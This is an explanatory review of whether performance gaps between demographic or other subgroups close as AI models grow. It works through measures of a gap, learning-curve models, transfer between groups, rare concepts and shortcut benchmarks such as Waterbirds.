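# Do performance gaps between groups close as AI systems become more capable?

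## What is a performance gap between groups, and what counts as closing it?

A performance gap between groups is a difference in an AI system's error rate between one part of the population and another. A speech recogniser may mishear one dialect more often than another, or a medical model may miss more disease in old patients than in young ones. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. AI systems have since become far more accurate on average. It is harder to say whether the gaps have narrowed, partly because two measures calculated from the same error rates can disagree about whether a gap shrank or grew.

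A *subgroup* is a part of the population that a system serves or evaluates, defined by a trait such as sex, age, skin tone, region, language or dialect. The trait need not belong to a person. For example, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) also divides medical images by source dataset and X-ray angle.

### How an average hides a subgroup

Developers mostly publish *aggregate capability*, meaning average performance over a whole test or set of tests, regardless of who or what the errors affect. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. A test has 100 items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong scores 90% but is useless to group B. A one-point change in group A's error rate moves the average nine times as far as the same change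 in group B's. An error on rare or under-represented cases that the average hides is a *tail failure*.

The remedy is to report results by group, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation. Evaluators usually split the test data by subgroup and compute the same measure, with its margin of uncertainty, for each. This can leave too few cases in each subgroup for a reliable estimate. *FRTE Demographics*, a page on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarises its face recognition tests, uses 50 subgroups, formed by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST has enough photographs for this, but most evaluators do not, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 25 cases has a margin of about 16 points either way. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) offers a partial solution.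 It fits a regression across the subgroups instead of calculating each result separately, which can give reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

Other subgroups appear in no records. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded attributes. Its accuracy was 0.87 overall and between 0.80 and 0.94 in the groups they could form from the records. They then used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 clusters by visual features and the model's predictions. Accuracy was only 0.61 in one cluster, where the model classified nearly everyone as ill. It detected 98% of the enlarged hearts there but correctly classified only 2% of the normal ones. Some of this follows from the method, since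 clustering on a model's predictions tends to group patients with high scores. The method less easily explains the results in another cluster, made up largely of heavy men, where accuracy was above average at 0.89 but the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

Accuracy can be misleading. Where few people have a disease, a model can miss most of them and still be right about nearly everyone. Different errors can also harm different people. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system on an office door, which harms the employer if it admits a stranger and harms an employee if it wrongly refuses them entry. A performance gap is always in a particular kind of error, so a system may have a gap between groups in one kind and none in another.

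The most common single summary is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup for which the system does worst. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, write it as a minimum over groups, which in plain notation is

WGA = min over all groups *g* of (correct answers in *g* ÷ cases in *g*).

In the 90-and-10 example, worst-group accuracy is 0%. *Change is Hard* (2023) also reports adjusted accuracy, the average on a test set with equally large groups, which is 50% in the same example. Worst-group accuracy is useful because high accuracy on a large group can't hide low accuracy on a small one. But it depends heavily on which groups are listed. Splitting the groups more finely can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and when the groups are small, the lowest score will often be low by chance.

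### The gap in points and the gap as a ratio

Suppose a system gets 20% of cases wrong for group A and 40% for group B, and a later version gets 2% and 6% wrong. The *absolute gap*, the difference between the two error rates in percentage points, has shrunk from 20 points to 4. The *error ratio*, one group's error rate divided by the other's, has risen from 2 to 3, so members of group B now face three times the risk of an error that members of group A face, even though both groups are much better off.

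The two measures part because group A's errors fell by 90% and group B's by only 85%. Public health researchers met this problem long before AI researchers did, and Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, work out the general condition. Call the higher rate *p*, the lower rate *q*, and their changes δ*p* and δ*q*. The ratio rises whenever

δ*p* − δ*q* > (*p* − *q*) × δ*q* ÷ *q*.

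In the example the left side is −34 + 18 = −16, and the right side is 20 × (−18) ÷ 20 = −18. Since −16 is greater than −18, the ratio goes up; the gap shrank by 16 points, and it had to shrink by more than 18 for the ratio to fall. When both rates are falling, the ratio must grow if the gap grows, but it can also grow while the gap shrinks. Between 1950 and 1988, for example, the difference between Black and white infant mortality in the United States fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07.

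Both the absolute gap and the ratio depend on the overall level of error. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared rich and poor families in 43 countries and found that absolute differences tend to be small where an outcome is either very rare or very common, and ratios tend to be large where it is rare. For an AI system, the absolute gap cannot exceed the worse-served group's error rate, so once that rate is 6% the gap is at most 6 points, however uneven the system. Almost any system whose errors approach zero will show a shrinking absolute gap, so the shrinkage is weak evidence that the system serves groups more evenly. The ratio, by contrast, can double with a handful of extra errors when errors are very rare.

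Dividing accuracies instead of errors can also mislead. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that the size of a relative difference in disease depends on whether one counts the people who have the condition or the people who do not. In the worked example, group A's accuracy goes from 1.33 times group B's (80% against 60%) to 1.04 times (98% against 94%), which looks nearly equal, while the ratio of group B's errors to group A's rises from 2 to 3. Barocas and colleagues prefer error rates because harm follows directly from errors and because readers stop noticing differences between numbers in the high nineties.

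Whether a gap is reported as a difference or a ratio can affect whether people believe it has grown. In *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, Harper, King and Young (2013) showed 40 undergraduates death rates for two made-up populations before and after a health programme, in cases where the difference fell but the ratio rose. Everyone saw the raw rates. Half also saw a graph of the difference, and 25% of their answers were that inequality had increased. Among the other half, who saw a graph of the ratio, 70% of answers were that it had increased. The experiment was small and tested only undergraduates, but an easy remedy is to publish both groups' error rates, before and after, so that readers can calculate either measure.

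The right measure depends on the question. To assess total harm, use of the absolute gap together with the size of the groups is appropriate. If each group brings 1,000 cases, group B suffers 200 more errors than group A under the old version and 40 more under the new one, and that reduction of 160 is a real gain. The ratio is better for assessing how unequally the remaining errors fall. In this example, group B's share of all errors rises from two-thirds to three-quarters. Moonesinghe and Beckles likewise recommend absolute measures for judging whether a disparity is shrinking and relative measures for judging whether it is on track to disappear.

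Someone who has to decide whether a system is fit for use may need neither measure of the gap, only whether the error rate is acceptable for each group. Suppose a hospital tolerates at most 5% errors. The old version of a system exceeds that limit for both groups, so the hospital uses it for neither. The new version meets the limit for group A but not for group B, so only group A can safely use it, even though the absolute gap has nearly closed.

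Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue for minimum standards of this kind, such as a minimum share of cancers found in every group, because the gap and the ratio can both improve without anyone benefiting. Raising group A's errors from 20% to 40%, for example, would close the gap without helping anyone. They call this *levelling down* and report that many technical methods for making models fairer do it to some extent, worsening results for the better-served group without benefiting the other. The choice of measure reflects an old dispute in political philosophy over whether what matters is equality itself, helping the worst-off first, or ensuring that everyone has enough.

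### What "scaling" can mean

The claim that gaps change as AI "scales" conflates several kinds of change. Developers can enlarge a model by adding adjustable parameters and train it on the same data, or keep the model as it is and train it on more data. They can also release a new product generation, in which the size, data, training methods and later fine-tuning all change together. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data or computing power.

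Only training a larger model on the same data, or the same model on more data, isolates a cause, because everything else stays the same. These two changes can come with different results. When Sarridis and colleagues compared image models that differed only in size, the larger ones gained 2.6 points of average accuracy but lost 4.2 points of worst-group accuracy on a test with misleading backgrounds. Larger training sets, however, tended to go with better worst-group results.

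"More data" is an incomplete description unless it includes whose data was added. Alloula and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and raised one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On chest X-rays, the model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training data included any. On skin images, accuracy for pictures from one source was almost 10% lower when the training data included none from that source. The same number of new examples could therefore change results substantially for one subgroup without affecting another.

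Comparing product generations shows whether the system now on offer serves groups more evenly than the last one, which is what a buyer or a patient would want to know. If the new generation serves group B better, though, the comparison cannot show whether model size, training data or deliberate repair caused the improvement. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined why 809 language models scored differently on a broad exam. Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into a model, accounted for 32% of the variation, and techniques particular to one developer or one model accounted for most of the rest. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance, but that figure does not separate the effects of size and data, because the researchers calculated compute by multiplying the two.

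### Close, persist or widen

As AI systems improve, gaps between groups can close, persist or widen. These outcomes are easiest to tell apart by comparing the proportion by which each group's errors fall. A gap *closes* if errors fall by a larger proportion in the worse-served group, so that both the absolute gap and the ratio of error rates shrink. It *persists* if errors fall by about the same proportion in both groups, so that the ratio stays flat. A constant absolute gap is a stronger form of persistence. A gap *widens* if errors fall by a larger proportion in the better-served group. In severe cases, the absolute gap also grows, or the worst-served group loses accuracy while the average rises.

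The table starts each time from errors of 20% for group A and 40% for group B.

| A's error afterwards | B's error afterwards | Absolute gap | Error ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 points | 1.6 | Closes on both measures |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | Persists as a ratio |
| 5% | 25% | 20 points | 5 | Persists in points, widens as a ratio |
| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 | Narrows in points, widens as a ratio |
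| 10% | 35% | 25 points | 3.5 | Widens on both, though B gains |
| 5% | 42% | 37 points | 8.4 | Widens on both, and B loses |
| 40% | 40% | 0 points | 1 | Levelling down |

If two groups have error rates of 2% and 6%, reporting only the 4-point difference or only the threefold ratio is misleading, so both are needed. Error rates of 5% for group A and 42% for group B are the most worrying case, because the average would not reveal the problem. If group A makes up nine-tenths of the test, average error falls from 22% to 8.7%.

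*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2023) gives a general reason to expect gaps to persist or widen. As a system reaches more people, it reaches more distinct communities, which may disagree about what a good answer is. A scaling law built on one measure of quality can then show steady progress that some of those communities do not experience. The paper argues from existing research and does not measure any gap over time, so it shows only how gaps could persist. Its argument does reveal a limit of every figure in the table, because error rates can become equal on a test whose idea of a correct answer suits group A better than group B.

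Ordinary measurement problems can also make a gap appear to exist or change. The test has to stay the same between versions of a system, and the change in the gap has to be larger than the margin of uncertainty. The groups should also differ in little else that affects the result. Barocas and colleagues note that in NIST's 2019 face recognition tests, systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. This may have been because the time between the two photographs differed across the groups.

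## Why might more data and larger models close a gap, or leave it open?

An AI model usually makes fewer errors as its training data grows. The improvement is fast at first and then slows, and a plot of error against the number of training examples is called a *learning curve*. Each group has its own curve, and what happens to a gap depends on how the two curves differ. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe each group's curve with the formula

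error = floor + *b* × *n*^(−*c*)

where *n* is the number of training examples from that group.

The *error floor* is the error that remains no matter how much more data of the same kind a developer adds. Noisy labels can cause one. If annotators mislabel 5% of a group's test cases, even a perfect system will appear to get 5% of them wrong. Missing inputs can also cause one. If medical records leave out the test that would settle a diagnosis, adding more such records won't supply it.

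The rest of the formula, *b* × *n*^(−*c*), is the error that more data can remove. A group whose cases are harder or more varied tends to have a larger *b*. If *b* doubles and *c* is 0.5, the group needs four times as many examples to reduce this error to the same level. The exponent *c* determines how quickly the error falls as data is added. Ten times as much data removes 68% of it if *c* is 0.5, but only 44% if *c* is 0.25. A group with few examples is at an earlier point on its curve.

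### A worked example

Suppose group A has ten times as many training examples as group B. Both have *b* = 5 and *c* = 0.5, but A's floor is 2% and B's is 5%.

| A's examples | B's examples | A's error | B's error | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.0% | 20.8% | 13.8 points | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 2.5% | 6.6% | 4.1 points | 2.6 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3.1 points | 2.5 |

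The gap shrinks towards 3 points, the difference between the floors, but no further. In the top row, 10.8 of the 13.8 points come from group B's shortage of examples and only 3 from its higher floor. In the middle row, the shortage adds only about 1 point, while the floor still adds 3. Collecting more data from group B therefore narrows the gap a lot early on but only a little later. With 62,500 examples, group B would match the 7% error that group A reaches with 10,000, but no amount of data would bring group B's error down to 2.5%.

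Changing the error floors changes the result. If both are zero, the error ratio stays at √10, or about 3.16, at every size, even as the gap shrinks from 10.8 points to 0.1. If both are 2%, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.05, because both groups' error rates approach the same floor. If only group B has a floor, the ratio climbs from about 4 to more than 100. The same growth in data can therefore close, preserve or widen a gap, and a single early measurement gives little idea which will happen.

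The groups may also differ in *c*. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, leave out the floor and write the error ratio as a power law of its own:

ratio = constant × scale^(*c* of the better-served group − *c* of the worse-served group)

where scale can mean data, model size or computing power. If the exponents are 0.5 and 0.4, every tenfold increase in scale raises the ratio by 26%. If they are the other way round, the ratio falls. In their own language models, school subjects converged while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind American English. The formula is handy for spotting a trend but risky to extend very far, since without floors a narrowing gap must eventually reverse, with the worse-served group overtaking the other.

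Real results are often less smooth than these curves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined an earlier set of experiments and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Floors are especially hard to estimate. In the top row of the table, group B's floor makes up less than a quarter of its error, and a modest change in the fitted *b* or *c* could hide it.

### Bias, variance and noise

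What would lower a floor depends on its cause. Chen and colleagues split each group's error into three parts:

- *Noise* is the error that the best possible model would still make with the available inputs.
- *Bias* is the extra error that comes from using a type of model that cannot fit the true pattern, however much data it has. (This is the statistical sense of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.)
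- *Variance* is the error that comes from the accident of which examples happened to be in the training set.

The gap between two groups is the difference in their noise, plus the difference in their bias, plus the difference in their variance. More data reduces variance. A more flexible model, which often means a larger one, reduces bias. Suppose a model can only draw straight lines and the true relationship is curved. The line will fit well in some regions and badly in others, and one group may fall mostly where it fits badly. A larger model can fix that, but it can also fit accidents in the data more easily, so for a group with few examples, bias may fall while variance rises.

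Neither more data nor a larger model reduces noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected error for both unless it gets additional information or accepts more bias or variance than the best possible model. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so its gap is the difference in noise. Closing that gap without new information means adding errors for the group with less noise, which is known as levelling down. The alternative is to measure something new about the people for whom prediction is poor.

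In practice, it is hard to tell how much of a gap is noise. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias are both defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which researchers usually don't have. It also warns that people often use "label bias" to describe noise that differs between demographic groups, although the three-way split counts this as noise.

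Chen and colleagues tried the approach on census records of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40%. With the full data, the model missed 39% of the men who were high earners and 45% of the women. From the fitted curves, the researchers estimated that unlimited data would narrow this 6-point gap to about 4 points. The model also wrongly labelled 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women as high earners, and the estimated gap with unlimited data was still about 8 points.

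The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and the gap was much wider among executives and managers (41% of women and 16% of men) than in all other occupations (54% and 46%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain more of the variation in managers' pay for men than for women. If so, finer job categories would help more than additional records.

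A group's share of the data does not determine how accurate a model is for that group. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, while white patients made up 71%. For book reviews, however, the researchers found a sizeable gap by the gender of the book's author and estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate it.

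### When one group's data helps another

The curves so far count only a group's own examples, as if developers trained a separate model for each group. They rarely do, for good reason. When Chen and colleagues tried it, errors rose for both groups because each model had less data to learn from. The case for expecting gaps to close rests largely on *transfer*, in which a model trained on both groups learns something from the majority that also helps the minority.

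Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add transfer to the formula. They write a group's error as

error = *s* × (own examples)^(−*p*) + *t* × (all examples)^(−*q*) + floor

where *s* measures how much the group depends on its own data and *t* how much it depends on everyone's. If *t* is zero, other people's data is worthless to the group. If *s* is zero, group membership is irrelevant to the task and any example is as good as any other. Many cases fall in between. Suppose that the same features predict an outcome in both groups, but one group's outcomes are all higher by a constant amount. A model can learn the shared relationship from everybody and needs the group's own examples only to learn the constant.

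Complete transfer would remove the part of the gap that comes from a shortage of examples. In the worked example, if all 11,000 examples were equally informative about both groups, the error rates would be 6.8% and 9.8% instead of 7.0% and 20.8%. Further scaling would not reduce the remaining 3-point gap, and the ratio between the error rates would rise from 1.4 towards 2.5 as the part of the error common to both groups shrank towards zero.

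Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found that the importance of a group's own data, relative to the total amount of data, varied widely. In a task with pictures of animals and vehicles, nearly all the improvement for each group came from its own pictures. In a skin lesion task, patients aged 55 and over gained almost nothing from younger patients' images, while the younger patients did benefit from the pooled data. The total amount of data mattered more in predictions of income, course completion and book ratings.

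The individual fitted numbers are unreliable, as Rolf and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer would be unwise to act on a single fit. In one test, they drew a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted the curves, and calculated which mix of genres would give the lowest worst-group error in a new training set of 40,000 reviews. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. On average, the method still gave a lower worst-group error than copying the population's proportions or splitting the data evenly.

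A sturdier result is that even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should give small groups more than their population share of the training data. This follows from the formula when groups differ only in size, because the error for small groups is still falling steeply as data is added. In the worked example, group B is 9% of the population but should make up about 18% of the training data. Developers may not notice this, because in experiments the average error hardly changed over a wide middle range of mixes, even though each group's error could change considerably.

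Rolf and colleagues had to train many models to find out whether a group needed its own data, but Alloula and colleagues propose a way to predict this. A trained network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and uses it to compute the answer. According to their *latent separation hypothesis*, the more differently the network represents a group's members from other cases with the same true answer, the more the group's results depend on its share of the training data.

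In their simplest test, Alloula and colleagues trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The network could ignore colour but had to distinguish one digit from another, and its representations of digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. Accuracy on high or low digits dropped sharply as their share of the training images fell, but accuracy on red or green digits barely changed when their share did.

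The pattern held for chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. More familiar explanations, such as a group's rarity in the original training data, the model's initial error on it, or an imbalance in its outcomes, did not consistently predict whether a larger share of the data would help. When the researchers trained networks from scratch or retrained every layer, the correlation between separation and sensitivity to the data mix ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Adding a training penalty that reduced separation by about 13% also reduced sensitivity, which is some evidence that separation contributes to sensitivity. In two large models built for radiology, balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy in the affected subgroups by about 3 points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

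The mathematical support is weaker than the experimental support. Alloula and colleagues prove that changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most twice the separation, plus any change in overall accuracy. For the high and low digits, the separation is 0.17, which allows a change of 34 points, so the limit rules out little. The experiments covered only yes-or-no tasks and mostly found small effects. They also changed the mix while keeping the number of examples fixed, so they do not show what happens when a dataset grows.

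Some of the groups with the worst initial results in these experiments hardly improved when their share of the training data rose, so a group's insensitivity to added data also doesn't show that it is treated equally. A shortage of examples was evidently not these groups' main problem, and noise or missing inputs would be natural explanations to check next.

### Room for everyone in a larger model

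Transfer can be harmful as well as helpful. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how training on one language helps or hinders another for every pairing of 38 languages. It also modelled the *curse of multilinguality*, in which adding languages to the training data makes a model worse at each of them because its capacity is limited. A larger model has more capacity, and *ATLAS* gives a formula for how much the model and its data must grow to accommodate more languages. If small languages do worse because they share limited capacity with large ones, scaling should help them.

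A larger model may help groups that are already better served more than it helps others. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) enlarged English language models while adapting them to other languages and compared them with models that stayed the same size, holding data and computing power equal. The extra capacity improved results, especially for languages with more training data, plausibly because a language needs enough data to make use of it. A larger model can therefore improve results for every language and still widen the gap between them.

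### The long tail

The main argument that gaps will stay open is that the world contains many rare things and models learn them slowly. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as objects, scenes and activities, appeared in five collections of captioned images. It then tested 34 models, including several versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the *logarithm* of its frequency, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by a constant factor.

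This means that adding data can leave the gap between common and rare concepts unchanged. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in examples, and a common concept has 1,000 times as many examples as a rare one. The common concept is then 30 points ahead, perhaps at 80% against 50%. If the whole dataset grows tenfold, both gain 10 points, reaching 90% and 60%. The absolute gap is still 30 points, but the ratio of their error rates has risen from 2.5 to 4. The gap starts to narrow only when accuracy on the common concept gets close to 100% and can't rise much further.

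Collecting more data from the same source is unlikely to change the proportions of different concepts. More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts also tended to be rare across datasets of 3 million to 400 million images, with concept frequencies correlating at 0.63 to 0.97 between datasets.

Still, Udandarao and colleagues mostly compared different concepts within a dataset, and did not test how performance on a single concept changed as its examples increased. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. A wormsnake, one of their rare concepts, is easy to confuse with other snakes. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and again in a collection of entirely synthetic images, but neither check controls for differences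 in difficulty between rare and common concepts.

They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, on which 40 versions of CLIP scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 kinds of object. But the gap narrowed among the higher-capacity models, where each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

Some later work also suggests that rarity is less of an obstacle than the straight line implies. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) examined 29 ImageNet classes that appeared fewer than ten times among 15 million training images. For 12 of them, CLIP got at least half the test images right. It scored 100% on a class with three examples, 0% on a class with one example, and 48% on a class for which the researchers found no examples. Their count may have missed some, but a few examples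 are evidently enough for only some classes.

A gap might close because a model can handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on photographs of objects that each appeared in its training data, but never together. CLIP matched these photographs to captions almost as well as it matched photographs of familiar combinations. Its performance depended on the product of the objects' individual frequencies in the training data, so one rare object could make an otherwise easy picture hard to match. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that balancing how often objects appear should help even if the dataset does not grow.

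*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) is less encouraging. It used synthetic images that paired an object with other concepts, and found that CLIP recognised the object less often when the concepts seldom appeared together in training, with a difference of 18 points and a correlation of 0.99. The two results may differ because ordinary photographs contain plausible combinations, while synthetic images don't have to. If the less encouraging result carries over to real photographs, it matters for groups of people, because a model might recognise stoves and village houses separately but still be worse at recognising a stove in a village house.

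*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is the most direct test of whether more data alone improves performance on rare cases. It compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion distinct image-text pairs. Each model saw 100 billion examples in total, so those trained on the smaller collection saw each pair ten times. With the larger collection, the largest model's error on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%, while its error in guessing the country of household photographs fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. Languages with little data also gained more than languages with plenty. The estimated floors on error changed too. The floor for guessing the region of a photograph fell from 45.3% to 41.0%, so a floor estimated from one collection of data may not hold for a more varied one.

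However, a model can get better at guessing where a photograph was taken without getting much better at recognising the household objects in it, for which error fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%. Wang and colleagues report that the larger dataset reduced disparities. This was true between world regions for all three model sizes, but the disparity between richer and poorer homes stayed close to 30 points, falling slightly for two of the models and rising slightly for the third. Changing the mix of languages in the data had a clearer effect. Seven languages with little data together made up 0.8% of the collection, and when the researchers raised each one to 1%, results improved markedly in those languages and worsened slightly in the others.

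## What happens to the worst-served group when only model size or data changes?

In theory a gap can close or widen as models and datasets grow, so only experiments can show which happens. Most experiments that change only a model's size or its data use a *spurious correlation*, or shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

### Tests with a built-in shortcut

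Waterbirds, the best-known test, consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training images, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model that uses only the background gets most of these images right but misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Three other common tests work similarly.

| Test | Task | Shortcut | Cases where the shortcut misleads |
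|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land, landbirds on water |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not? | The celebrity's gender | Blond men |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another, follow from it, or neither? | A negation in the second sentence | Sentences with a negation that contradict nothing |
| UrbanCars | City car or country car? | Background and a nearby object | City cars beside a cow in the countryside |

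Each group in these tests combines a true answer with a trait, such as "blond" and "male". UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), has two shortcuts and therefore eight groups. The paper found that making a model rely less on one shortcut tends to make it rely more on others.

The groups for which the shortcut fails are rare. The smallest one makes up about 1% of the training images in both Waterbirds and CelebA, so a model can do badly on it and still have a low average error. For a type of linear model, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a shortcut can reduce the error on new data, as long as the new data resembles the training data. Training for average accuracy therefore does little to reduce a model's reliance on the shortcut.

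A shortcut can also be hard to remove from a trained network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared how a network processed the same image with and without a misleading cue. In early layers, replacing the network's internal values at the cue's location could undo the cue's effect. This stopped working in later layers because the cue's influence had spread.

### Larger models when training gives rare groups extra weight

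If developers know which group each training example belongs to, they can give the groups equal weight. An image from a group with 1% of the data then counts 50 times as much as an image from a group with 50%. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of different sizes in this way. (An overparameterized model is one with more than enough capacity to fit every training example.)

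On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small image network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. The network was then made up to 96 times wider, and versions wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60% of that group. Their average error was lower, so the gap widened. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 features had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, and models that fitted all the training images did no better than 42.4%.

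Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by *memorisation*, in which a model fits a training example using details that don't help with other examples. A small model cannot memorise much. Extra weight on rare groups makes errors on them count for more, so the small model has to use features that work for every group, such as the shape of the bird. A large model can fit every training image, and the extra weights then have little effect because no training errors are left to weigh.

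Many different large models would fit the training data perfectly, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce one that memorises as few examples as possible. Suppose the shortcut is right for 2,700 of 3,000 training examples, while the genuine feature is noisy and gives the wrong answer for 30% of them. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise 300 examples and one that uses the genuine feature has to memorise 900, so training favours the shortcut. If the shortcut were right for only half of the examples, a model that used it would have to memorise 1,500, and training would favour the genuine feature.

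Their simulations fit this account. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, a small model had the lowest error on the worst group, 28.5%, while the largest models had errors of about 55% on it. But larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones when the groups were equally large or when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise.

The paper also proves a version of the claim for a simplified linear model, in which a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group and a small one misclassifies less than a quarter. The proof assumes the shortcut gives the right answer for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples, so it shows that the mechanism can work but does not help predict how large the effect will be on ordinary data.

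If this explanation is right, removing majority examples should help, because a model that uses the genuine feature would then have fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data. The two models had almost the same average error. With groups of equal size, making the model larger reduced both the average and the worst-group error.

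### Larger models in ordinary training

Developers often do not know which group each example belongs to, and ordinary training minimises the average error. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested whether increasing model size also harms the worst-served group in that case. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model. Some models had been *pretrained* on a large general dataset, and others started from scratch.

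Larger models did no worse than smaller ones on the worst-served group in any of these settings. Among pretrained models, larger ones did steadily better on that group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. Models trained from scratch did not improve on the worst group with size in any of the tests.

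This is compatible with the earlier result because the extra weights in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments had steered small models away from the shortcut, and larger models lost that benefit. When they trained without the extra weights, small models had no such benefit to lose, and worst-group error was high at every size. In their linear analysis, a large enough model ends up the same with or without the extra weights. The memorisation account may also explain why pretraining matters. A pretrained network can already recognise many features of birds, so the genuine feature is less noisy and leaves fewer examples to memorise.

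Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed ordinary training mathematically. They assume that two groups have the same distribution of inputs *x* but that the outcome *y* depends on the inputs differently:

minority: *y* = *β*₀ · *x* + noise

majority: *y* = *β*₁ · *x* + noise

where *β*₀ and *β*₁ are lists of coefficients. The angle between them measures how much the groups differ. At 0° the inputs push the outcome in the same direction in both groups, and at 180° whatever raises the outcome in one group lowers it in the other. The model cannot tell the groups apart from their inputs, so it has to make the same predictions for both. Maity and colleagues regard this as the worst case for the minority.

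They then split the minority's error into variance and bias, with bias here including the influence of the majority's coefficients. They studied a model similar to a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. Once the model was large enough to fit all the training data, making it larger reduced each part of the minority's error or left it unchanged. This held for every angle and every majority share they examined.

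The result depends on the type of model and task. In a plain linear model with little noise, increasing its size worsened predictions for the minority. When the model chose between two categories instead of predicting a number, increasing its size always helped the majority, but it helped the minority if the angle was below 90° and harmed it if the angle was above 90°. Most of the tests with shortcuts involve choosing a category, so they are closer to this less reassuring case.

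Maity and colleagues conclude that large models are "unlikely to magnify disparities across groups". This goes further than their main result, because the gap can widen even if the minority's error falls, as long as the majority's falls by more.

### Balancing the answers

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of model size also depends on how common each answer is in the training data. CelebA has almost six people without blond hair for every one with it. Balancing these two answers, unlike balancing groups, doesn't require knowing each person's gender.

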